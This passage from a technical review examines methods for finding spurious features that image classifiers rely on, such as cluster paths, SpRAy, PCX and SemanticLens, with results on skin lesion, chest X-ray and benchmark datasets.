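$$a(P,P') = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[P_l \neq P'_l].$$

If 2→5→1 becomes 2→5→3, the agreement is two thirds. The table gives averages for the hair network, where σ is the strength of the added noise.

| Change to the photo | Path agreement | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
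| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Noise, σ = 0.25 | 90% | 93% |
| Noise, σ of 0.5 or more | below 40% | 73% |
| Rotation up to 10°, shift up to 5%, resizing up to 10% | 77% | 90% |

The last column, which the paper calls accuracy, must be the share of photos that keep the label the network originally gave them. It is 100% for unaltered photos, even though the network classifies only about 87% of test photos correctly.

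Kroeger and Bindschaedler see an early warning in these results, because the paths change before the answers do. That order may partly result from the units of measurement. An agreement of 90% over four layers could mean that 40% of the photos changed cluster at one layer or that 10% changed at all four. K-means also divides a continuous cloud of activations into clusters, so a photo near a boundary can cross it without the network handling it very differently.

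A modified version of the method flags inputs as unfamiliar when their paths are rare. It scored 0.97 on average (0.5 is chance) for networks trained on faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10, better than three established methods. But this version clusters six summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean and the maximum, so we can infer little from its success about the paths that people inspect.

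### Noisy pictures, refitted clusters and retrained networks

Path agreement is one of three things that "stability" can mean, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, through noise or rotation | The network and the cluster centres | A picture keeps its cluster |
| The sample or random seed used for clustering | The network | The same clusters return |
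| The random seed used for training | The training data and design | A new network learns the same strategies |

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for explanations of eye scans. It tests separately whether the explanations remain stable under image artefacts and when running the same scan through the system again.

The cluster path experiments test only the first row. Kroeger and Bindschaedler started k-means from ten random positions, kept the best result and fixed every seed at 0. This lets others reproduce their clusters, but it leaves open whether another seed or sample would give the same ones. To measure that, von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines instability as the expected distance between clusterings of two samples, $S_n$ and $S'_n$:

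$$\text{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n), \mathcal{C}_K(S'_n))\big], \qquad d(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{C}') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{C}(X_i) \neq \pi(\mathcal{C}'(X_i))\big].$$

The renumbering $\pi$ is necessary because cluster 2 in one run may be numbered 5 in the next. The distance is then the share of points whose cluster numbers still differ. In cluster paths, small differences add up across layers. If 95% of pictures kept their cluster at each of four layers, and the changes were independent, about 81% would keep their whole path.

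Clusters can be wrong even if they appear on every run. In one of von Luxburg's examples, the data form three groups, two of them close together. K-means with two clusters merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though two clusters are too few. The same may be true of the patch network's early layers, where the split between blue and everything else could appear on every run and still hide the mixed colours. Too many clusters tend to make the result unstable. With two well-separated groups and three clusters, k-means has to split one of the groups, and which one depends on the starting positions.

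Related methods give mixed evidence about whether refitting produces the same result. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, used k-means to group parts of pictures by their activations and noticed little variation between random starts. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) fitted five sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of concepts, to the same network's activations. Heavily used concepts matched almost perfectly across the five, but rarely used ones differed widely. If clusters behave similarly, a small group with a spurious feature is among the least likely to reappear when the clustering is rerun.

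Retraining can change a classifier's concepts as well as the clusters. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared two bird classifiers that differed only in the seed for their final stage of training, and found an average concept similarity of about 0.89. The similarity was about 0.80 for two classifiers that shared this seed but had different earlier training.

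The differences can be much larger. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found this for vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of small patches. They applied the network's final classification step to each patch and checked whether patches showing the object scored higher for its class than background patches. In controlled experiments, training runs of the same design could end with either the object or the background scoring higher. They also proved that a toy transformer can implement the same optimal rule either way.

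*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) uses a design that would also suit cluster paths. It trains 200 text classifiers with different seeds, keeps those with similar accuracy, and compares their LRP scores only on texts that they all label the same way, so that differences in the scores can't come from differences in the predicted labels.

### A vision transformer with 28,712 paths

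Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied their method to ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They clustered 150,000 pictures at three inner layers, with 20 clusters each, and at the output, with 100. Of the 800,000 possible paths through these clusters, the pictures followed 28,712, or 3.6%. They take this as a sign that the network concentrates on a small fraction of the possible paths, but 150,000 pictures could have followed at most 19% of them.

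The 1,000 most common paths cover 47% of the pictures, and the other 27,712 paths have about three pictures each. A person could look through the common paths, but a rare strategy would be hard to tell from chance. There are also only 100 output clusters for 1,000 labels, so pictures with different labels can share a path, and a path may not describe a strategy for any one label.

The researchers named the clusters by showing GPT-4o mini, a language model, groups of pictures whose paths differed at only one layer and asking what distinguished the groups. It suggested "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones" at the first layer, and "clear-sky backdrop" and "cloudy backgrounds" later in the network. Other names, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", are too vague to check. All the names describe what the pictures have in common, which may not be what the network responded to.

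### Features that are present but not used

The main objection to cluster paths is that they are based on activations, which show what a network represented but not whether it used that information for its answer. PCX clusters relevances instead for this reason. For example, İrsoy and Alpaydın trained one network to predict all 40 of CelebA's labels at once and traced the paths that lead to "rosy cheeks". The two main clusters differed in hair colour. The network may use hair colour to detect rosy cheeks, but it also has to predict hair colour for other labels, so its activations would carry that information anyway. Relevances for the "rosy cheeks" output could help to distinguish between these explanations.

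The same doubt applies to the hair network. One of its paths for grey hair contains mostly men in formal suits, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that clothing very likely guided the decision, but they did not test this by editing the suits. They have stronger evidence that warm backgrounds guided decisions on one path for blond hair. That path includes several brown-haired people whom the network classified as blond, and CRAFT, a separate method that estimates how much each concept matters to the output, also ranked warm colours highly for blond hair.

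Kroeger and Bindschaedler accept that their method provides "statistical correlation" and no causal guarantees. They say it complements causal analysis of a network's parts, and they recommend using it alongside other methods. This is a reasonable defence of cluster paths as a quick way to find suspect strategies, since the clustering itself took less than two minutes for the 150,000 ImageNet pictures. It doesn't support their stronger claims, such as that the paths let people see which concepts "drive prediction". Boubekki and colleagues are more careful, saying that their own clusters of activations are not meant to explain the prediction.

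The reply also doesn't address the problem that clusters of activations can miss a feature the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. The visible clusters therefore followed the easy feature alone.

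K-means groups points by distance, so it favours features that cause a lot of variation. A coloured square is about as easy as a feature can be, and the patch network used almost nothing else. If a network relied equally on the patch and the animal's shape, its paths might still split only by colour. Editing the patches would then confirm that colour mattered, but the paths would give no reason to test the shape.

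## Skin lesion and other medical classifiers

Dermatologists have written rules for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, whereas nobody has written rules for recognising a carton in a photo. The ABCDE rule lists asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colours, a large diameter and evolution over time as warning signs. The 7-point checklist awards points for melanoma criteria, and a diagnosis usually takes three points, which requires at least two criteria. People can use such rules to judge whether a classifier relies on a recognised warning sign, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, or on something else, such as a band-aid beside it.

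The rules don't settle some cases. A single photo can't show whether a lesion has changed. Doctors also sometimes place a ruler beside a lesion, and the diameter criterion makes it harder to judge whether a network should use it. A network that used the scale to measure the lesion would have a valid strategy, while one that only detected the ruler would be relying on a doctor's decision to measure. A heatmap could look the same in both cases.

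The classifier in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* first predicts which of the characteristics dermatologists look for are present in a lesion, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. This makes the last step easy to check, although the network could still use a spurious feature to predict one of the characteristics. When a classifier diagnoses directly from the image, researchers have to work out its strategies afterwards.

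### Comparing pictures and comparing concepts

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, searched for spurious features in four datasets:

- ISIC 2019, the 25,331 skin lesion photos that Anders and colleagues had also used
- HyperKvasir, with 10,662 pictures from inside the digestive tract, which they divided into "disease" and "no disease"
- a part of CheXpert with 28,878 chest X-rays, some of which show an enlarged heart
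- PTB-XL, with 21,837 recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs).

The researchers trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on each image dataset, and a one-dimensional variant of ResNet50 on the ECGs. On ISIC 2019, the VGG16 reached 82% accuracy, the ResNet50 88% and the vision transformer 79%. Some artefacts were already in the data, and the researchers inserted others into a single class of each dataset. For example, they added a black circle, resembling the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma photos.

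Their two ways of finding a spurious feature start from the same table of relevances, with a row for each picture and a column for each concept. For the toy network's three horse pictures, the rows are (8, 0, 0), (8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9). The first method compares rows to produce groups of pictures for a person to look at. It puts the first two pictures together, as SpRAy does at an inner layer. The second method compares columns, such as (8, 8, 0) for the saddle and (0, 0, 9) for the tag, and groups concepts that the network uses for the same pictures. The person then sees each concept in a group with its own example pictures.

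In both cases, Pahde and colleagues plotted the distances in two dimensions and looked for outliers. They also applied PCX, whose prototypes can represent both common and rare strategies. The table shows what they found with each method.

| Artefact and network | Clusters of pictures | Groups of concepts | PCX prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | Red skin instead |
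| Black circle, ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | Clear prototype |
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | Outlier | Group, not an outlier | Clear prototype |
| Insertion tube, VGG16 | Group, not an outlier | Group, not an outlier | Prototype without a matching concept |
| Pacemaker, VGG16 | Outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |
| Extra brightness, VGG16 | Outlier | Not found | Prototype with concepts that are hard to interpret |
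| Static noise, ECG network | Group, not an outlier | Outlier | Clear prototype |

The static noise was in half the recordings of its class, so pictures of it formed an ordinary group in the plot. The extra brightness produced a distinct cluster of X-rays, but a person looking at a concept's examples could hardly tell that brightness was what they shared. A search that used only the plot or only the concept examples would have missed something.

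The vision transformer trained with timestamps is a more worrying case. When Pahde and colleagues put a timestamp on every test picture, its accuracy fell from 93% to 42%, while ResNet50's fell from 97% to 60%, so the transformer relied heavily on the timestamp. PCX showed a clear timestamp prototype for ResNet50 but none for the transformer, whose prototypes differed mainly in medically valid features. Someone who inspected only the transformer's prototypes would probably have approved a badly flawed classifier.

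As with the horse photos, the researchers already knew which artefacts to look for, so it is unclear whether other people would notice these groups and name them correctly.

### From a band-aid cluster to labelled photos

In ISIC 2019, band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi, which are ordinary moles. Pahde and colleagues took the photos of these moles, computed the relevance of each concept after the third of ResNet50's four main blocks, and kept its highest value in each photo. Photos with band-aids formed a separate cluster, as Anders and colleagues had also found earlier. A person then had to decide that a band-aid is not evidence of a harmless mole.

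The cluster need not contain every photo with a band-aid, and a repair works better with a complete list. Pahde and colleagues therefore use the cluster as a starting point for a search:

1. They label the cluster's photos as having the artefact and all others as clean, then use these labels to find the artefact's direction, $h$, as in ClArC.
2. They score every photo that still has the label "clean" by how far its activations $a(x)$ extend along that direction, $s(x) = h^{\top}a(x)$.
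3. A person inspects the photos with the highest scores and corrects their labels.
4. They fit the direction again and repeat the process until the labels stop changing.

Ranking the photos by score lets a person see the likely cases first, without inspecting all 25,331. In tests with rulers and pacemakers, some of the highest-scoring pictures without an artefact label did contain the artefact, which revealed mistakes in the existing labels. In one photo, the skin marker was barely visible.

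The search has two weaknesses. Step 2 considers only photos labelled clean, so a photo that entered the first cluster by mistake keeps its wrong label. The search can also miss unusual versions of the artefact. If the first cluster contained only blue band-aids, for example, an orange one might score too low for anyone to inspect.

Pahde and colleagues used held-out test data to measure how well the scores separated pictures with an artefact from those without. The table gives the average precision for directions and for the best single concept, both after ResNet50's third block. A perfect ranking scores 1.

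| Artefact | Direction | Best single concept |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Directions usually did better because several concepts can respond to one artefact and a single concept can respond to several things. The layer also matters. After the fourth block, a single concept found pacemakers better than the direction did (0.95 against 0.77).

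The researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a random picture with the artefact scores higher than a random picture without it. This measure can make a poor ranking look good when an artefact is rare. In an early layer of VGG16, the best single concept for band-aids had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.44. With about 2,500 test photos, an AUROC of 0.98 means an average of about 50 clean photos rank above each photo with a band-aid, and a person would have to look through them.

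These scores test only the ranking part of the search. Pahde and colleagues do not report how many photos anyone inspected, how many rounds the search took, or how much the labels improved in each round.

### What people have to know

Pahde and colleagues call their method semi-automated and say that experts must judge the outliers, because an outlier may reflect a medically valid strategy that the network rarely uses. For example, a rare form of melanoma could produce a small, separate cluster that the software can't distinguish from one caused by rulers in the images.

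| Decision | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|
| Which class and layer to analyse, and which groups to examine | How the network and the clustering work |
| What the pictures in a group have in common | What the equipment, markings and normal anatomy look like |
| Whether that feature is valid evidence for the diagnosis | The disease, and how hospitals collected the pictures |
| Whether a high-scoring picture contains the artefact | An agreed definition of the artefact, including faint or partial cases |
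| Whether to remove the feature, and at what cost in accuracy | How doctors will use the classifier, and how harmful each kind of error is |

The researchers would ideally have a group that includes both model developers and medical experts judge which strategies are undesirable. Almost anyone could tell that a classifier shouldn't rely on band-aids, but red skin is harder to judge. PCX found a prototype for ordinary moles that relied on red skin, and judging it requires knowing whether redness is evidence about the lesion or only reflects the patient's skin. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a network may represent colours that matter for diagnosis together with natural differences in skin tone, so removing one could damage the other.

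Judging a feature correctly doesn't show how the network uses it. Concepts that respond to rulers stood out for melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis, a harmless growth. These concepts were the same for melanoma and benign keratosis, so the network can't simply be using rulers as a sign of melanoma. Rulers might support different diagnoses in combination with other features, or they might stand out in relevance scores whether or not the network depends on them, as watermarks did in networks that hadn't learned to use them.

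### Repairs tested on inserted artefacts

Pahde and colleagues tested repairs only on artefacts they had inserted, so their results do not show whether any repair stopped a network from relying on band-aids. For ISIC 2019, they used the black circle. When they added it to every test photo, all three networks diagnosed melanoma in at least 85% of the photos that showed something else.

They compared three kinds of repair. RRR, short for "Right for the Right Reasons", gives the network further training and penalises it for being sensitive to the pixels of the artefact. If $m$ marks those pixels, the training minimises

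$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_x \log f(x) \circ m\big)^2,$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second. RR-ClArC does the same for sensitivity along the artefact's direction at an inner layer. P-ClArC removes that direction without retraining, and its reactive version does so only for selected pictures, such as those that seem to contain the artefact. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean photos, then on photos with the circle.

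| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 25 | 87 / 28 | 81 / 27 |
| RRR | 82 / 73 | 84 / 51 | 77 / 59 |
| RR-ClArC | 82 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 81 / 31 |
| P-ClArC | 42 / 58 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 84 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 81 / 30 |

No repair was best for all three networks, and none restored accuracy completely. P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on clean photos, probably because the direction it removed also encoded useful features. The reactive version avoided most of this loss.

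The transformer's results show why a repair needs a test on edited pictures as well as a sensitivity measurement. RR-ClArC reduced the output's average sensitivity along the artefact's direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on photos with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network had stopped responding to the direction but still relied on the circle, so the direction must have captured only part of how the network represented the circle.

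The circle is also an example of how a person can misname a feature. People see a large black area, but the heatmaps showed that the networks responded mainly to its edge. In VGG16, the area that the researchers located automatically had an overlap of at most 14% with the full black region. RRR still worked almost as well with automatic masks of what the network used (70% or 73% on photos with the circle, depending on the version) as with exact masks of the black region (73%). In ResNet50, the automatic masks did less well, with 43% or 44% against 51%.

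### Comparing concepts with the ABCDE rule

Instead of finding a cluster first and asking a doctor about it afterwards, researchers can write down the acceptable concepts in advance. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this with the help of CLIP, a type of network trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the pictures that activate a concept most strongly, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP lists into a single list, $\vartheta_k$. It then compares this list with the lists for written descriptions:

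$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \,\in\, \text{valid}} \big[\, s(\vartheta_v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \,\big].$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $\vartheta_0$ is the list for an empty description. A second score, $a_k^{\text{spur}}$, uses descriptions of spurious features. If a concept has a similarity of 0.30 to "band-aid", 0.22 to "blue-white veil" and 0.20 to the empty description, its spurious score is 0.10 and its valid score is 0.02. A person needs to look at any concept that matches neither list.

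Dreyer and colleagues used this method, with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, to audit a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other lesions in ISIC 2019. Their list of valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, with entries such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and also covered signs of other skin conditions. Their list of spurious concepts included hairs, rulers, band-aids and red skin. The network had learned several valid concepts, including irregular streaks and the blue-white veil, but also spurious ones for red skin, blue band-aids and rulers. Red skin and blue band-aids were highly relevant to the answer "other", and rulers were slightly more relevant to melanoma.

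The band-aid result agrees with the cluster that Pahde and colleagues found in a different network. Ordinary testing would not reveal the danger because the test set has no melanomas with band-aids.

Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 concepts in the layer they had audited. In the other, they retrained the network without the affected photos and pasted artefacts at random into the rest. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photos, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The researchers also tested the network on photos with added artefacts. Deleting the concepts reduced its sensitivity to them only slightly, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma photos by more than 20%. Retraining greatly reduced its sensitivity to all three artefacts tested (band-aids, rulers and red skin). The labels therefore identified real weaknesses,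 but the 40 concepts were only part of the cause of those weaknesses.

The red tint is a less precise test than the band-aid because it covers the whole photo, including the lesion. Colour is one of the ABCDE criteria for melanoma, so some of the lost accuracy may come from changing the lesion's colour, which is valid evidence.

The researchers describe SemanticLens as "operating without human input". The matching is automatic, but people wrote both lists of concepts it uses, and some entries are very similar. "White spots" and "vascular skin" are on the spurious list, while "white dots" and "vascular lesion" are on the medical one. A small difference between two CLIP scores could therefore cause a valid concept to be labelled spurious. A single photo also can't show how a lesion changes over time, so the medical list uses visible signs such as "bleeding" and "crusty surface" instead.

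SemanticLens evaluates concepts one at a time, but a strategy is a combination of concepts, and features can mislead a network more in combination than alone. In an ImageNet example from the same work, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that had no ox but contained features a ResNet50 associates with oxen. When the pictures contained only one of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, the network's "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from its scores for real ox photos (AUROC above 0.98). With all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half the pictures.

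### Chest X-rays and an inherited strategy

Many medical datasets are small, so researchers often start with a network already trained on a larger collection. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied one such network, PubMedCLIP, a CLIP network trained further on radiology images and their captions. They fed its output into a simple classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

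The X-rays came from two sources. One was a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection made between 1992 and 2015, so none of its patients had COVID-19. The other was a GitHub collection with 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positives and negatives. On the test set, it correctly classified all 45 NIH X-rays but misclassified 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40%) as positive. The 40% is a rough estimate because the sample is small, but the contrast with the NIH X-rays is large.

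To find out whether the problem began in PubMedCLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues asked why it represented two X-rays as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries in their two lists. If one entry responded to lettering and another to shadows in the lungs, lists of (3, 1) and (4, 1) would have a similarity of 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13, of which 12 came from the lettering. An extension of LRP called BiLRP traces each product back to pairs of places in the two pictures:

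$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big),$$

where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th entry for picture $x$, and $\otimes$ multiplies the relevance of every place in one picture by that of every place in the other. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from text-like annotations. PubMedCLIP was right to represent these X-rays as similar, but the reason had nothing to do with the disease.

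The classifier can inherit this flaw because its score is a weighted sum of the same similarities:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(x_i) + \theta.$$

The $x_i$ are training X-rays, the weights $\alpha_i$ come from training, and $\theta$ is a constant. Most negative training examples were from the NIH, and the annotations that supported negative answers were usually in the upper right corner. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the different annotations on the GitHub negatives, which made them less similar to the NIH negatives.

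This explanation is plausible, but the two sources differ in more than their annotations, and the researchers did not erase the text from the X-rays and run the classifier again. They did test the effect of text on photos of trucks. Adding a text logo to every photo lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on the original CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised accuracy on the photos with logos to 85.0%. The logo hardly affected classifiers based on two other pretrained networks that had not learned from captions. CLIP's reliance on text therefore probably comes from its training task of matching pictures with captions, since text in a picture often helps with the match.

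Someone who clusters the strategies of one X-ray classifier may discover that it relies on text annotations and repair it, but the next classifier built on PubMedCLIP could have the same problem. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the pretrained network itself. Judging which strategies are undesirable is then harder, because one pretrained network is used for many tasks. Text is a spurious feature for diagnosing COVID-19, but a program that sorts X-rays by their printed labels would have to use it.

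## Five datasets where the true groups are known

Lapuschkin and colleagues could not score SpRAy's horse clusters for accuracy because they had no list of the true strategies. To get such a score, Delzer and Bender assembled image datasets in which they knew the value of a spurious feature for every picture, trained networks that came to rely on that feature, and counted how often SpRAy's clusters agreed with the known values.

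### Sets with ten pictures in the rarest group

Every picture has one of two labels and one of two confounder values, which makes four groups. The table shows the networks' accuracies in per cent before any repair. Where there are two numbers, they are for the symmetric and asymmetric versions of the dataset.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Confounder | Average group accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
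|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright red square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 / 68.1 | 1.8 / 12.0 |
| CelebA Smiling | Not smiling or smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 / 59.4 | 7.3 / 1.0 |
| CelebA Blond | Not blond or blond | Gender | 72.7 / 76.2 | 38.2 / 40.6 |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer | Hospital that supplied the image | 55.3 / 75.4 | 9.2 / 42.1 |
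| Follicles | Primordial or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 48.1 |

Squares is an artificial dataset in which a small red square appears at a random place on a plain, slightly noisy background. For Smiling, Delzer and Bender added a watermark to the lower right corner of every celebrity photo and varied its opacity. Blond uses the same photos without a watermark. Camelyon17 contains microscope images from two hospitals, with a pinker tint at one and a more purple tint at the other. Follicles contains images of egg follicles from rat ovaries at two stages, which biologists tell apart by the layers of cells around the egg. Delzer and Bender treat follicle size as the confounder, though this choice is open to dispute.

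Each version of every dataset except Follicles has 1,000 pictures. In the symmetric version of Smiling, 490 of the people who are not smiling have a transparent watermark and 10 have an opaque one, and these numbers are reversed for people who are smiling. In the asymmetric version, the people who are not smiling are split 250 to 250 and those who are smiling are split 490 to 10. Of the 1,000 pictures, 800 are used for training and 200 for validation, which is used to choose between trained versions of a network. A group of 10 therefore has 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. Follicles was too small to cut down like this, so its 1,507 pictures keep their natural proportions.

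Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random starting weights on each of the nine sets and kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. They then measured accuracy separately in the four groups and took the average,

$$\text{AGA} = \tfrac14\big(\text{Acc}_{A^-} + \text{Acc}_{A^+} + \text{Acc}_{B^-} + \text{Acc}_{B^+}\big),$$

where A and B are the labels and the signs are the two values of the confounder. The network for symmetric Squares got 97.5% of the validation pictures right, but its average group accuracy on new pictures was 51.1%, and it got only 1.8% right in its worst group. It had learned to read the background and almost ignored the red square.

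### Six true members among thirty

SpRAy's task was to split each class by the confounder. The table covers the rare groups. The numbers of correct pictures follow from the percentages Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset | Rare group | True size | Size of SpRAy's group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
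| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, transparent watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy, second hospital | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
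| Follicles | Large primordial | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | Small growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

Neither version of Blond yielded usable labels, and nor did asymmetric Smiling. (The paper's text lists symmetric Smiling as the unusable version, but its tables report results for symmetric Smiling and leave the asymmetric version blank.)

The paper calls its percentages "label accuracy", but they measure precision. SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group for people who are not smiling but have an opaque watermark, with a precision of 20%. It therefore found 6 of the 10 true members, a recall of 60%, and mixed them with 24 false ones. A person who looked at five pictures from this group would on average see one with an opaque watermark. The figures for the rest of the class are consistent with this. SpRAy put 470 pictures in the common group, and 99.1% of them, or 466, belonged there. The other 24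 of the common group's 490 true members are the false ones in the group of 30.

A precision of 20% is still ten times what a random draw from the class would give. But the total number of correct labels across all four groups would hide how poor the labels are. SpRAy labelled 964 of the 1,000 pictures in symmetric Smiling correctly. Guessing the watermark from the class alone, transparent for people who are not smiling and opaque for people who are, would get 980 right.

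The Follicles row lists 660 large growing follicles, but the dataset description gives 459 in total, so it is unclear which pictures the row covers.

### Why some sets gave poor labels

Delzer and Bender explain the results mainly by how complex the confounder is. Background brightness is simple and fills most of the picture. Gender depends on many smaller features, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin, which need not occur together. The result on Smiling surprised them, because SpRAy first became known for finding a tag in horse photos. But the horse photos either had the tag or did not, whereas every Smiling photo has a watermark that varies only in opacity.

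Another possible reason for the result on Blond is that the networks relied less on the confounder. They got about 40% of their worst group right, compared with 1.8% for symmetric Squares. The known groups are defined by what is in the pictures, so SpRAy can only recover them to the extent that the network treated those pictures differently. A clustering method that ignored a feature the network barely used would be working correctly. This doesn't explain the results on asymmetric Smiling or the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. Those networks got 1.0% and 9.2% of their worst groups right, so they relied heavily on the confounder and SpRAy missed it.

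The small size of the rare groups must also have hurt, since ten faces may have little in common besides the watermark. But group size can't be the whole explanation. The healthy tissue in asymmetric Camelyon17 has 250 pictures from each hospital, and SpRAy labeled only about 67% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In the same dataset, 9 of the 11 pictures SpRAy put in its group for the rare cancer images belonged there.

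*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* describes a related test in which the artefact was common. It trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, with a 2 × 2 pixel grey box in the corner of half the pictures of one class, and trained others on the unaltered pictures for comparison. When the box was moved to the other class, every network trained with it did worse than its counterpart, so all of them had learned to use it. The separation score τ, which Anders and colleagues had used to rank ImageNet classes, should then have been higher for these networks. It rose considerably for some pairs of classes, but less consistently than accuracy fell.

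### Clusters drawn by hand

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms on the eigenvectors, but these almost never gave usable labels, so the labels in the table did not come from an algorithm alone. They suspect the algorithms fail because the groups differ so much in size.

An invented example shows how this happens with k-means, which looks for clusters with the smallest total squared distance to their centres. Suppose 490 heatmaps lie evenly along a line 1 unit long, and 10 more sit together 1 unit beyond its end. Putting the 10 in their own cluster gives a total of about 41. Cutting the line in half and adding the 10 to the nearer half gives about 25, so k-means favours this split, even though a person would notice the gap immediately. Of the four algorithms, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by empty space, occasionally worked.

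Delzer and Bender therefore drew the clusters themselves in ViRelAy, a browser program that shows each picture as a dot on a two-dimensional map. A user can move the pointer over a dot to preview the picture, or select a region to see its pictures and their heatmaps. The dots' positions come from t-SNE or from UMAP, a similar method. UMAP separated groups more sharply but also tended to break the large group into pieces, which a user could mistake for extra strategies. t-SNE often showed a continuous band of pictures ordered by the confounder, with no clear place to divide it. t-SNE worked best with a perplexity of 10 to 70, and UMAP with 5 to 60 neighbours. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several maps together.

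The layer the relevances came from mattered most. For Squares, layer 6 separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, while layer 12, near the output, broke up the large group and followed brightness less closely. For Smiling, Camelyon17 and Follicles, the last layers usually worked better. This fits the idea that early layers handle simple features, but someone who doesn't know the confounder can't use that idea to pick a layer. The number of eigenvectors is hard to choose for the same reason. A few can isolate one dominant confounder, but may be too few for a feature like gender that has many parts.

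Clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters either. On the celebrity photos, heatmaps that made sense to a person often led to poor clusters, and on Squares, poor-looking heatmaps led to very good clusters. Delzer and Bender conclude that heatmaps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person can read them.

Since they knew the confounder when they chose layers and drew boundaries, the results in the table are probably close to the best SpRAy could do on these datasets. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same results, and say that drawing clusters by hand introduces some subjectivity. No second person drew the clusters independently, so the size of this effect is unknown. ViRelAy can export a selection to a file, which would at least let other researchers check which dots someone had circled.

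### A black bar and a coloured background

In two cases SpRAy grouped the images by something that Delzer and Bender had not planned. A few Camelyon17 images from the first hospital have a black bar across part of the image. In the symmetric set, nearly all the images from that hospital show healthy tissue, and by chance all those with a bar do. SpRAy separated the images with the bar but did not separate the two tints. In Blond, the map often arranged the images by background colour instead of by gender.

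These are failures here because the purpose was to label a particular confounder, and a repair based on the bar would leave the network's reliance on tint unchanged. They could be successes for someone searching for unknown faults, since the bar predicted the label perfectly in the training data and a pathologist would easily reject it as spurious.

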